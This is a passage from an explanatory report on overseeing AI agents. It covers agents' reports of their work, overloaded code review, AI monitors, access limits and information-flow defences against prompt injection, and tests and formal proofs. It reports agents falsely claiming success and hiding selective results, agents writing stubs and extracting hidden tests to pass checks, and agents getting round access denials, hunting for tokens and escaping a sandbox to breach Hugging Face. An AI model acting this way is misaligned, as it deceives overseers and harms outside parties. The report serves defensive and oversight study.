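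Agents can be very accurate on a narrower question, such as whether they solved a problem. *AutoformBench* (2026) had agents write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents' reports of whether they had solved a problem agreed with an independent grader in 2,959 of 2,969 cases. In the other ten, the agents falsely claimed success. A proof checker can settle this yes-or-no question, which probably explains most of the difference from the file reviews.

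Agents that operate a computer's ordinary screen and menus have no such checker. *CURA* (2026) compared two of them on the same 361 tasks. When the agents claimed to have finished a task, the stronger one was right 81% of the time and the weaker one 45%. The weaker agent declared failure 142 times. The stronger agent never did, although it failed about a fifth of the tasks, so its user would have fewer failures to find but would have to find them without the agent's help.

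Some misleading reports contain no false statement. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes research agents that ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Without the selection, most of the claimed improvement disappeared.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by having the harness write the parts of the report that don't need judgement. Smyth and colleagues used no AI model to count the files each agent had read. A harness could do the same count and print "31 of 40 files opened" beside the agent's conclusions. This would make the most basic false claims easy to spot, though it wouldn't show whether the agent had understood the files.

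### More work than reviewers can read

Even an accurate record helps only if someone has time to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double engineers' output, measured in pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

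The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more developers were active, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The number of pull requests per reviewer therefore doubled. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

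Although people commented on a smaller share of changes, they commented on more changes than before because the total grew so much. But the same figures imply that the number of changes no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

It isn't clear how much harm this did. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes weren't unusually likely to need a quick fix. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and are poor indicators of whether the code will be easy to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had embraced AI and put no limit on its use.

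*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Comments per line of code fell for both kinds of change.

Developers disagree about how much of an agent's work people should review. Some see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from making them more productive, and others think people must stay involved at every step. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review of code. An intermediate view is that people should review only selected concerns, which requires a way to select them.

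### Pointing people to the decisions that need checking

Sun and colleagues tested whether a monitor, a separate AI model that reads the record, can make that selection. Their benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software tasks.

SpecGAP removes several requirements from a task's documentation but leaves the code that implements them. The monitor has to find the undocumented behaviour, such as scoring unanswered questions in a way that could reverse a ranking of models.

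SilentSwap changes five behaviours in the code but not in the documentation, and the existing tests don't detect the changes. For example, a program that should accept only exact matches might now accept answers with a similar meaning.

FeedbackTrace uses real coding sessions in which a user later objected to something the agent had done, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The monitor gets only the record from before the objection, and has to identify the disputed decision and cite the evidence for it.

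The researchers also built a tool to organise the record for the monitor. It splits a session into small pieces of evidence, each labelled with its place in the original. It then groups the pieces into units, each containing a demand, the agent's action and its response. It sorts the units by task and links tasks that refer to one another. For the hotel assistant, one unit might contain the request for a room near the conference, the inbox search, and the agent's statement that the conference runs from 11 to 14 May. The tool follows fixed rules and doesn't use an AI model, so it can't invent evidence. The monitor then reads the organised record and makes the judgement.

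Eight models served as monitors, and the table gives their average scores. The measures differ between the rows, but 1 is a perfect score on each.

| Test set | What the score measures | Ordinary record | Organised record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| SilentSwap | Explaining what changed | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| FeedbackTrace | Citing at least one key piece of evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 |

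The improvements are modest, though on SilentSwap the average score for locating the changed code rose much more, from 0.41 to 0.56. The tool was therefore better at showing monitors where to look than at helping them understand what they found. On FeedbackTrace, even the best monitors cited none of the key evidence in 39% of sessions, although they had been told that every session contained a decision worth checking.

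Long records were harder, and they are the ones people most need help with. For three of the models, the average FeedbackTrace score with the ordinary record fell from 0.67 on the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 on the longest third. The organised record raised the score on the longest sessions by about 0.11, less than half of the drop.

Outside a benchmark, a monitor also has to recognise when nothing needs checking. Sun and colleagues tested three models on sessions with and without a decision worth raising. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions with one and 88% of those without, so its alerts were nearly useless for telling them apart. GLM-5.3 did best with the organised record, flagging 54% of the sessions with such a decision and 16% of those without.

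If one session in ten contained such a decision, then out of 1,000 sessions GLM-5.3 would correctly flag 54, miss 46 and raise 144 false alarms. Reading the 198 flagged sessions is far less work than reading all 1,000, but a reviewer who finds nothing in about three out of four may soon start to dismiss the alerts, as users do with permission prompts.

Checking whether an agent's report matches its record may be easier than checking all of its work. Yang and colleagues built a detector that makes only this comparison, so it can't catch a bad decision that the agent reports truthfully. On 419 real reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given only a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims. The detector still needs an independent test, because the same team defined the categories,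 labelled the reports and built the detector.

Sun and colleagues also built their tool into OpenAI's Codex and ran it on five research tasks based on documented failures. In one, the agent had to choose the best version of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. One version, trained on 80 extra examples, scored 90 out of 120, while the original scored 86. Eight of the extra examples were slightly altered copies of records in the scoring data, so the comparison was unfair. Without the tool, Codex delivered this version and reported an improvement. With the tool, Codex traced where the examples came from, told the user and kept the original.

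Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks when it had the tool. But the researchers ran each task only once with the tool and once without. The tool also made Codex stop and review its work at set points, which may have helped as much as the organised evidence did.

These tests also leave out the person who receives the alerts. Flagging one decision in a long session suggests that the rest are fine, as a row of green ticks does, but the monitors in these tests missed a large share of the decisions that mattered. An alert for the hotel booking should therefore include the evidence and the limits of the check: "The agent used the dates in this email. Your inbox mentions another Lisbon conference. Nobody has checked the distance to the venue." The traveller can confirm the right conference in seconds and knows that the distance still needs checking.

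## How do limits on access and reversible actions make oversight possible?

An agent needs less supervision if it can't do serious harm or if people can undo what it does. A traveller who gives the hotel assistant a card with €250 on it doesn't have to watch for a €3,000 payment. Such limits are reliable only when software outside the model enforces them, and they usually make the agent less useful. The enforcement can also fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an environment meant to isolate them from the internet.

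### Six kinds of limit

| Limit | What it does | For the hotel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives the agent only the access its task needs | It can read the traveller's email but not send or delete any |
| Sandbox | Closes the agent off from other files, programs and networks | It can open booking sites but not the traveller's documents |
| Spending cap | Blocks payments above a set total | It has a virtual card with €250 on it |
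| Separate credentials | Gives the agent its own logins, which the owner can cancel at any time | It has its own account on the booking site and no bank login |
| Staging copy | Keeps the agent's changes away from the real data until someone accepts them | It edits a draft of the calendar |
| Stop control | Ends the run and cuts off access from outside the model | One button ends the run and freezes the card |

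Permissions that cover a whole type of action can be too broad. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found 14 cases in which an attacker wanted the same type of action that the user's task required, so a rule based on type couldn't block the attack without also blocking the task. For example, permission to pay for a hotel room also allows an agent to pay for the wrong room. A useful limit therefore also restricts details such as the payee, the amount and the dates.

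Credentials need similar care. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that keeps the user's passwords and keys on their own device. To send a lunch invitation, the software fetches the key for the email account but not the one for the bank. It can also show the model a placeholder instead of the real key.

A stop control has to work even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Typing "stop" into the conversation only gives the model another instruction, and a payment may go through before the model processes the message. When Claude Code runs unattended, Anthropic's harness ends the process if its classifier has blocked too many actions.

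### What a cap and a refund are worth

Suppose the traveller needs a room for one night at €200. There is a 5% chance that the assistant books the wrong night or the wrong hotel. There is also a 1% chance of something worse, such as a prompt injection that gets it to pay a fraudulent seller everything the card allows, normally €3,000. If the room is refundable, the traveller notices nine in ten wrong bookings in time, and cancelling takes €2 worth of effort. The fraudulent seller refunds nothing. With these invented figures:

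expected loss = 0.05 × (loss from a wrong booking) + 0.01 × (loss from fraud)

| | €3,000 card limit | €250 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable room | €40.00 | €12.50 |
| Refundable room | €31.09 | €3.59 |

The cap greatly reduces the loss from fraud but does nothing about ordinary wrong bookings, which the refundable rate helps with. If a check prevented all these losses and took €5 worth of the traveller's attention, it would be well worth making without either protection, but not with both in place.

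The refundable rate saves €8.91 on average, so it isn't worth an extra €15 on these figures. If the chance of a wrong booking were 20%, it would save about €36 and be worth it.

The cap also helps because nobody knows the real chance of a successful prompt injection. Without a cap, the traveller has to guess that chance to decide how closely to watch the agent. The cap keeps payments to €250 even if the guess is wrong. But it has to apply to the total, since an agent with a limit of €250 per payment could still spend €3,000 in 12 payments. A cap also doesn't stop the agent from giving away a passport number.

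### Rules in a prompt and rules in software

An instruction such as "never spend more than €250" only influences what the model proposes, but a bank can decline any payment above that amount.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of enforcement using AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injections. It has 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded, compared with 20 when a model first removed the tools that the task didn't seem to need.

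The researchers' own system, FIDES, let through 21 attacks with its policy checks off and none with them on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks with the checks on, but the researchers inspected these and judged that they were not real attacks. FIDES was otherwise the same in both tests, so the difference came from the policy checks.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted material, it should be impossible for that material to trigger an action with harmful side effects. A warning in the prompt can't guarantee this, because the model may still follow instructions planted in the material.

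### How CaMeL would book the hotel

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this principle to an agent's whole run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes one model that plans, a separate model that reads untrusted material, labels on the data, and policies that software checks before each tool call.

1. **Plan.** The planning model sees the traveller's request and the list of tools, but no emails or web pages. It writes a short program that finds the conference email, gets the dates and venue, searches for hotels, picks a refundable room under €200 and pays for it.
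2. **Reading.** Ordinary software runs the program. It passes the email to the reading model, which has no tools and must answer in a fixed form, in this case two dates and an address. If the email also says to forward the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no forwarding step and the reading model can't add one.
3. **Labels.** The software labels each value with its source and with who may see it. The dates come from an email, the price from a booking site and the €200 limit from the traveller. Anything calculated from these values inherits their labels.
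4. **Policy check.** Before the payment, the software compares the labels with the policy. For example, the policy might allow the card number to go only to the traveller's chosen booking site, and require the traveller to confirm any dates that came from an email.

CaMeL's default policy would block this payment. According to Tallam and Miller, it rejects any tool call whose details depend on untrusted data, and here the hotel, price and dates all do. Someone therefore has to write a policy that allows the booking without allowing much else. Tallam and Miller warn that this becomes difficult in organisations with hundreds of tools, where rules multiply and start to conflict.

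The labels come from information-flow control, a technique that computer scientists developed in the 1970s. Costa and colleagues use two rules for combining them. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. When two pieces of data *x* and *y* are combined, only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

Suppose only the traveller and the airline may see a passport scan, and only the traveller and the hotel may see a booking email. A message that draws on both can then go only to the traveller. If a prompt injection gets the agent to write such a message to the hotel, the software blocks the message without having to detect the injection.

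### What the guarantee covers

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, explain that separating the planner from the reader protects the "control flow", meaning which steps run, in what order and under what conditions. This separation doesn't ensure that the data in those steps is true. If the conference email gives the wrong date, CaMeL will book the wrong night unless the policy requires the traveller to confirm the date.

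*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to book a hotel whose reviews contained a recommendation for a different hotel, planted by an attacker. With the protection in place, the agent booked the right hotel, but it also quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted recommendation. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack, although the rules allowed public reviews to reach the user.

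These rules can't catch the planner's own mistakes either. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say that information-flow rules can replace human approval as a defence against attacks, but not in general. If the planner misreads the request and looks for a hotel in the wrong city, the labels won't reveal the error. The rules also assume that the request is trustworthy, which may be false if the traveller has pasted in text from a stranger.

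### What the protection costs

Reported task completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. Tallam and Miller say it completes 67% of AgentDojo tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL's published code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own competing system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. The rerun connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have affected the result. The security result is more dependable than either completion rate because it follows from CaMeL's design, while completion also depends on the model and the setup.

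Costa and colleagues compared agents in a single setup, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

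Policy checks cut the ordinary agent's average completion rate across the four environments from 84% to 42%. FIDES raised it to 50% by hiding untrusted text from its planner. The planner can pass a hidden email to a tool without reading it, or have a separate model answer a question about it. It can also read the email, but the checks then block any later action that requires trusted input.

In the travel environment, GPT-4o often struggled to work with hidden text. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, so the loss in task completion should shrink somewhat as models improve.

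The rest of the loss comes from tasks whose steps depend on untrusted material. The planner can work out roughly what steps "Book a hotel for the conference" needs without reading the email, but "Do what the organiser's email asks" could require almost anything. About 44% of the banking tasks were of this kind, compared with 5% of the office tasks.

Blocking the last few attacks can sharply reduce how many tasks an agent completes. In tests of *SPA* (2026), four attacks succeeded without data-flow rules and none of 949 succeeded with them. The same rules cut task completion from 53% to 29%, mostly because they blocked data from outside sources from entering sensitive tool calls. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a bank, but probably not for someone whose assistant can spend only €250.

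### Fewer approvals for the same protection

Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons overlook the main benefit of these rules. They say an unprotected agent should have to get approval before every consequential action, so agents should be compared on how much they can do without it. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and Prudentia, the researchers' new design, completed 59.1%.

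Prudentia gives its planner the rules in advance, so the planner can look for a way to do the task without breaking them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data once. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email instead of approving ten separate actions. Prudentia needed up to 2.9 times fewer approvals than the ordinary agent, with equal or better task completion.

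However, a careless endorsement can do more damage than a careless approval, because it lets through every action the email leads to. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would review the requests and stop any action that came from an attack. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests this is too optimistic. Fewer requests should help, and Kolluri and colleagues suggest that each request could show where the data came from.

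Agents that work from a screen are harder to protect because they normally need to see the result of one click before choosing the next. Foerster and colleagues had a model write the whole plan beforehand, with branches for what the screen might show. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

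Splitting the planner from the reader may not always be necessary. The system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* uses an ordinary agent loop and enforces its rules through a programming language's type system, which checks what each piece of code may do with data. On AgentDojo, it was about as useful as CaMeL.

### Acting first and undoing later

Patil and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the proposal for it. For example, they suggest that tasting a cake is probably better than checking the recipe. Their prototype therefore lets an agent act, then gives the user a chance to undo the action. They concede that the process may matter more than the result for something like an audit report.

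For a database, the prototype can hold the agent's changes until the user commits them (makes them permanent) or restores the earlier state. This is dependable, but other users may have to wait. Alternatively, a model can write a command that reverses each change. This avoids the wait, but the command may be wrong, so the software first tests it on a small artificial database.

Some actions can be undone only if the software prepares for it. It can restore a deleted email if it made a copy first. It can also group several steps so that either all take effect or none do. If the hotel assistant reserved a flight and then found no room in Lisbon, it would cancel the flight.

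For actions that can't be undone, Patil and colleagues propose "damage confinement", which means limiting the worst that can happen. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank account. They also recommend "dry runs", in which a service shows what a request would change without changing it. They don't measure how often their reversals work. Caper, which tries out commands on a sealed copy of a project, offers better evidence that the general approach reduces harm.

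Undo also depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. In the hotel calculation, if the traveller noticed only half of the wrong bookings before the refund deadline, the refundable rate would save €4.95 on average instead of €8.91. People often miss errors even when they study an agent's trace, so noticing may well be the weak point.

Nobody can make a recipient unread a message or a stranger forget a passport number. Deleting a file is permanent if there is no copy. Even a successful reversal may leave damage. For example, a traveller who cancels a booking gets the money back but may find that the hotel near the venue is now full.

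Designers can make some of these actions reversible by delaying them. The assistant could hold an email in the outbox for ten minutes, or prepare a draft for the traveller to send. A delay doesn't help once a website has received private data, so it is better to give the agent such data only when the task requires it.

### Incidents with missing limits

In one example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching for other access tokens. With separate credentials, the agent's environment would have contained only the token for its own task, and the search would have found nothing to misuse. Another agent tried to restructure a live database. A staging copy would have let it test the change without endangering real records.

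In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending requested information from an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. When the portal denied the request, the agent got around the restriction and opened non-public files, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. Officials said the portal held aggregated statistics rather than patient records. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

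The missing protection here seems to have been a stop control that responds to a refusal, such as a harness that pauses the run when a website denies access and asks a person whether to continue. Alerts also failed. OpenAI learned of the activity in August, two months later, and the Australian government says it received no notice until 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach.

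The most serious of these incidents happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets.

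OpenAI had a sandbox but not enough protection in case it failed. The fixes in OpenAI's technical report include tighter limits on network access, several layers of confinement, regular security tests and better alerts. The report also claims that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. People had a chance to step in earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

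A sandbox can weaken oversight if people stop watching because they believe it is sealed. Designers need to test the barrier regularly and monitor attempts to cross it. This is still much less work than following everything the agent does, since most of its actions can stay inside the sandbox.

### Whether tight limits make agents useless

An agent with very tight limits may be too awkward to use. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Users may respond by switching the limits off, as many already do with permission prompts, which leaves them less protected than if they had kept a looser limit.

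Limits hinder an agent more when its work is more varied. A hotel assistant needs only a few permissions, whereas an assistant that might have to do anything needs far more. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, and recommends building more specialised ones.

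On narrow tasks, limits can even make an agent more useful. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, where attackers had planted instructions in posts. Prudentia blocked every attack without asking for a single approval, and with all four models it completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. Because the posts were hidden, the planted instructions couldn't distract it. But the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the results are little evidence about more complicated work.

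Designers can also make the limits stricter as the possible harm increases. Tallam and Miller suggest three levels for CaMeL. Reading open information would need only a basic check. Changing the user's own files would need a quick confirmation if the change relied on untrusted data. Irreversible or externally visible actions would need the full checks and strong proof of the user's approval. The hotel assistant could then search with only a basic check, but it would need confirmation for some calendar changes and face the strictest checks when it pays. Tallam and Miller haven't tested these levels on agents, but the idea fits the expected-loss calculation, in which protection is worth more when a mistake would do more harm.

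Users also need an easy way to relax one limit without removing the rest. If the only suitable room costs €260, the assistant could ask to raise its €250 cap for that booking, and the software could restore the cap afterwards. Without this option, the traveller may give the assistant their ordinary card, which has a €3,000 limit.

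## Can tests and proofs replace reading the agent's work?

In May 2026, the engineer Jarred Sumner supervised AI agents while they rewrote 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or about 49,000 lines a day. Reading one day's work at 500 lines an hour would have taken about 97 hours. Sumner read some of the new code himself and relied on tests, a compiler and AI reviewers for the rest. These checks worked well but missed at least 19 faults. Mathematical proofs can rule out some faults that tests miss, as long as someone can state exactly what the program should do.

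### How the agents rewrote Bun

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. Many of its bugs came from memory mistakes, such as using a piece of memory after releasing it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that Zig, the language Bun was written in, leaves memory management to the programmer. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, so Sumner had agents translate Bun from Zig to Rust, changing its behaviour as little as possible. He estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year to do the same work.

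Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with the model, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. After that, up to 64 agents worked at once. Two other agents reviewed each change without seeing its author's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the change was wrong. In one case, the new code gave a library some memory, then freed it while the library still needed it. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewer caught the fault.

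Bun's existing test suite was the main check. It could run unchanged on the new version because it didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On one Linux system, the suite makes nearly 1.4 million comparisons in 60,624 tests. Sumner accepted the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running.

When agents made mistakes, Sumner changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when he asked them to get every part of the program to compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that compile without doing the work, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the agents stopped using them within hours.

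### What the checks missed

By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (things the rewrite had broken), and his team had fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line that checked a result also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust removes it from the version that users get, so the file never reached the list. The fault didn't appear in the version that developers use for debugging.

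Another regression occurred because an agent wrote 64 where the original code used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. The agent had left a comment calling the number a "stand-in", so anyone who read that line or searched for such comments could have found the problem.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed new code. This is a good question, although Kelley leads the Zig project and so isn't a neutral critic. Part of the answer is that the new code only had to behave like the old code, which the agents could consult line by line. Rust's compiler also catches many memory mistakes that the tests had missed. But neither the old code nor the compiler helps much with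 a bug that the agents copied faithfully, and the filename code contained one of those too.

Sumner isn't neutral either, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. But there is some outside evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code and found the Rust version of Bun inside it, which supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic has shipped it to users since June. The company Prisma tested the new version in its own service and found that it behaved better than the old one. Prisma also warned that people still had to review the translated code and rework parts of it in pieces small enough to understand, so the checks postponed some of the reading but didn't replace it.

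Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks the method requires an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well. A team that asks agents to build something new has no old version to compare it with, and usually no finished test suite.

### What a passing test shows

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose an agent writes a function that counts the nights in a hotel stay, and a test checks that 11 to 14 May gives three. A function that always returns three will pass. So will one that subtracts the arrival day from the departure day, but for 30 May to 2 June it gives −28 instead of three.

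Passing tests are evidence about the cases someone thought to try. The same limit applies to Miri, a tool that checks Rust programs for certain serious errors. According to its documentation, code is definitely faulty if Miri finds an error, but if it finds none, one may still appear with other inputs or when events happen in a different order on another run.

Even a very large test suite leaves gaps. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 describe a bug from the previous release that gave two variables the same name. Some programs failed to load, and others could run but calculate wrong values. The team fixed the bug and added a test for it. Test suites often grow this way, so they are best at catching mistakes that someone has made before.

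One way to look for unknown mistakes is fuzzing, in which software generates huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. After the rewrite, Bun's team ran its parsers (the parts that read code and data files) about 100 billion times this way, leading to around 15 proposed fixes. However, a plausible wrong answer is harder to recognise than a crash. A fuzzer could run the hotel function on millions of dates without detecting a wrong number of nights, unless someone had specified the right number.

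It also matters who writes the tests. If an agent mistakenly counts the day of departure as a night, it may write a function that returns four nights for 11 to 14 May and a test that expects four. The test will pass because it repeats the code's mistake. Bun's tests were better evidence because they existed before the agents started. Bun 1.4 also adds 1,517 tests from Node.js, an older program with a similar purpose, whose developers can't have shared the agents' misreadings.

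The developers who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they accepted passing tests as proof were therefore assuming, perhaps without checking, that the tests covered the important cases and that the expected answers were right.

### When the tests are wrong

Professional test sets contain many errors too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each based on a real request to fix or improve software. A model is given the request and the code but not the tests, and it solves the problem only if every test passes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for at least 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

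In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the request, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the request.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model often failed, and flawed tests are one reason for such failures. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the set. Three experts had reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024, to remove flaws like these. People evidently find it hard to check tests, just as they do code.

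Some models had also seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce, word for word, the original fix or details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. A model can pass these tasks by remembering the answer, so a pass is weak evidence of how it will do on a user's own project.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests so thin that an incomplete solution can pass, which is the fault that matters most to an overseer. Human reviewers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, put the figure at 4.1%. AI reviewers may therefore be less reliable at noticing what a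 test leaves out.

The best models pass 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound one would also have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach that score. It may do so by guessing an unstated requirement, remembering the original fix or submitting incomplete work.

### When the agent games the test

An agent can also pass a test by cheating. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

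The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The interval is so wide when cheating is excluded because this removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

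The stubs in the Bun rewrite were a milder case of the same problem. Sumner wanted working code and checked whether it compiled, and stubs compile. When it is possible to pass a check without doing the task, an agent may find a way to do so, even if nobody left the gap deliberately.

A pass is weaker evidence that a program is correct if the agent has learned to get faulty programs past the tests. Suppose that 70 of every 100 programs an agent writes are correct, and that the tests pass all of those and catch 80% of the faulty ones. Then 76 programs pass, of which 70 are correct, so a pass raises the chance that a program is correct from 70% to 92%. If the agent learns to get 80% of its faulty programs past the same tests, 94 programs pass, and a pass raises that chance only to 74%.

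Designers can reduce the problem by using access limits outside the model to prevent the agent from reading or editing the tests. They can also use several kinds of check, as Sumner did, since a stub that compiles should still fail a test of what the function does. METR thinks the wording of instructions also affects how much agents cheat, so it is worth saying plainly which shortcuts are forbidden.

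Hidden cheating is worse than cheating people can see, so a fall in detected cheating is good news only if the detector still works. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported this model's misbehaviour. If a later model seems to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the model may only have learned to avoid detection.

### How a proof works

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification for every input the specification allows. The specification is written in a precise logical language, and a computer checks the proof.

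Suppose the hotel assistant needs a function that sorts a list of prices from lowest to highest. The obvious specification is that the output must be in order:

output[*i*] ≤ output[*i* + 1] for every neighbouring pair

A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no pairs that could be out of order. A computer would accept a proof that this useless function is correct.

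The specification must therefore also say that the output contains the same items as the input. Even this needs care. If the input is €189, €145, €189, then the output €145, €189 is in order and contains no price that wasn't in the input, but one hotel has disappeared. The specification has to count the copies of each price:

count(*v*, output) = count(*v*, input) for every price *v*

Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for any list of prices, so a program that meets both has to sort correctly.

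The proof can be short. One method finds the lowest price and puts it first, then finds the lowest of the rest and puts it second, and so on. After any number of rounds, the prices at the front are in order and none is higher than any remaining price. This is true before the first round, when the front is empty. Each round keeps it true by adding the lowest remaining price to the end of the front. When no prices remain, the whole list is therefore in order. The method only swaps prices, so none are lost. Unlike a test, which checks one list, this proof covers lists of any length.

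When a proof checker verifies that a program meets its specification, the overseer can read the specification instead of the program. A sorting function's specification takes two lines, whether the function itself takes 50 lines or 5,000. The overseer doesn't have to read the proof either, even if an AI model wrote it, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

An agent could still try to cheat by weakening the specification. Many verification tools also let a programmer assume a statement without proving it, and anything follows from a false assumption. The harness should prevent the agent from editing the specification and reject any new assumption that a person hasn't approved.

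### How well models write verified code

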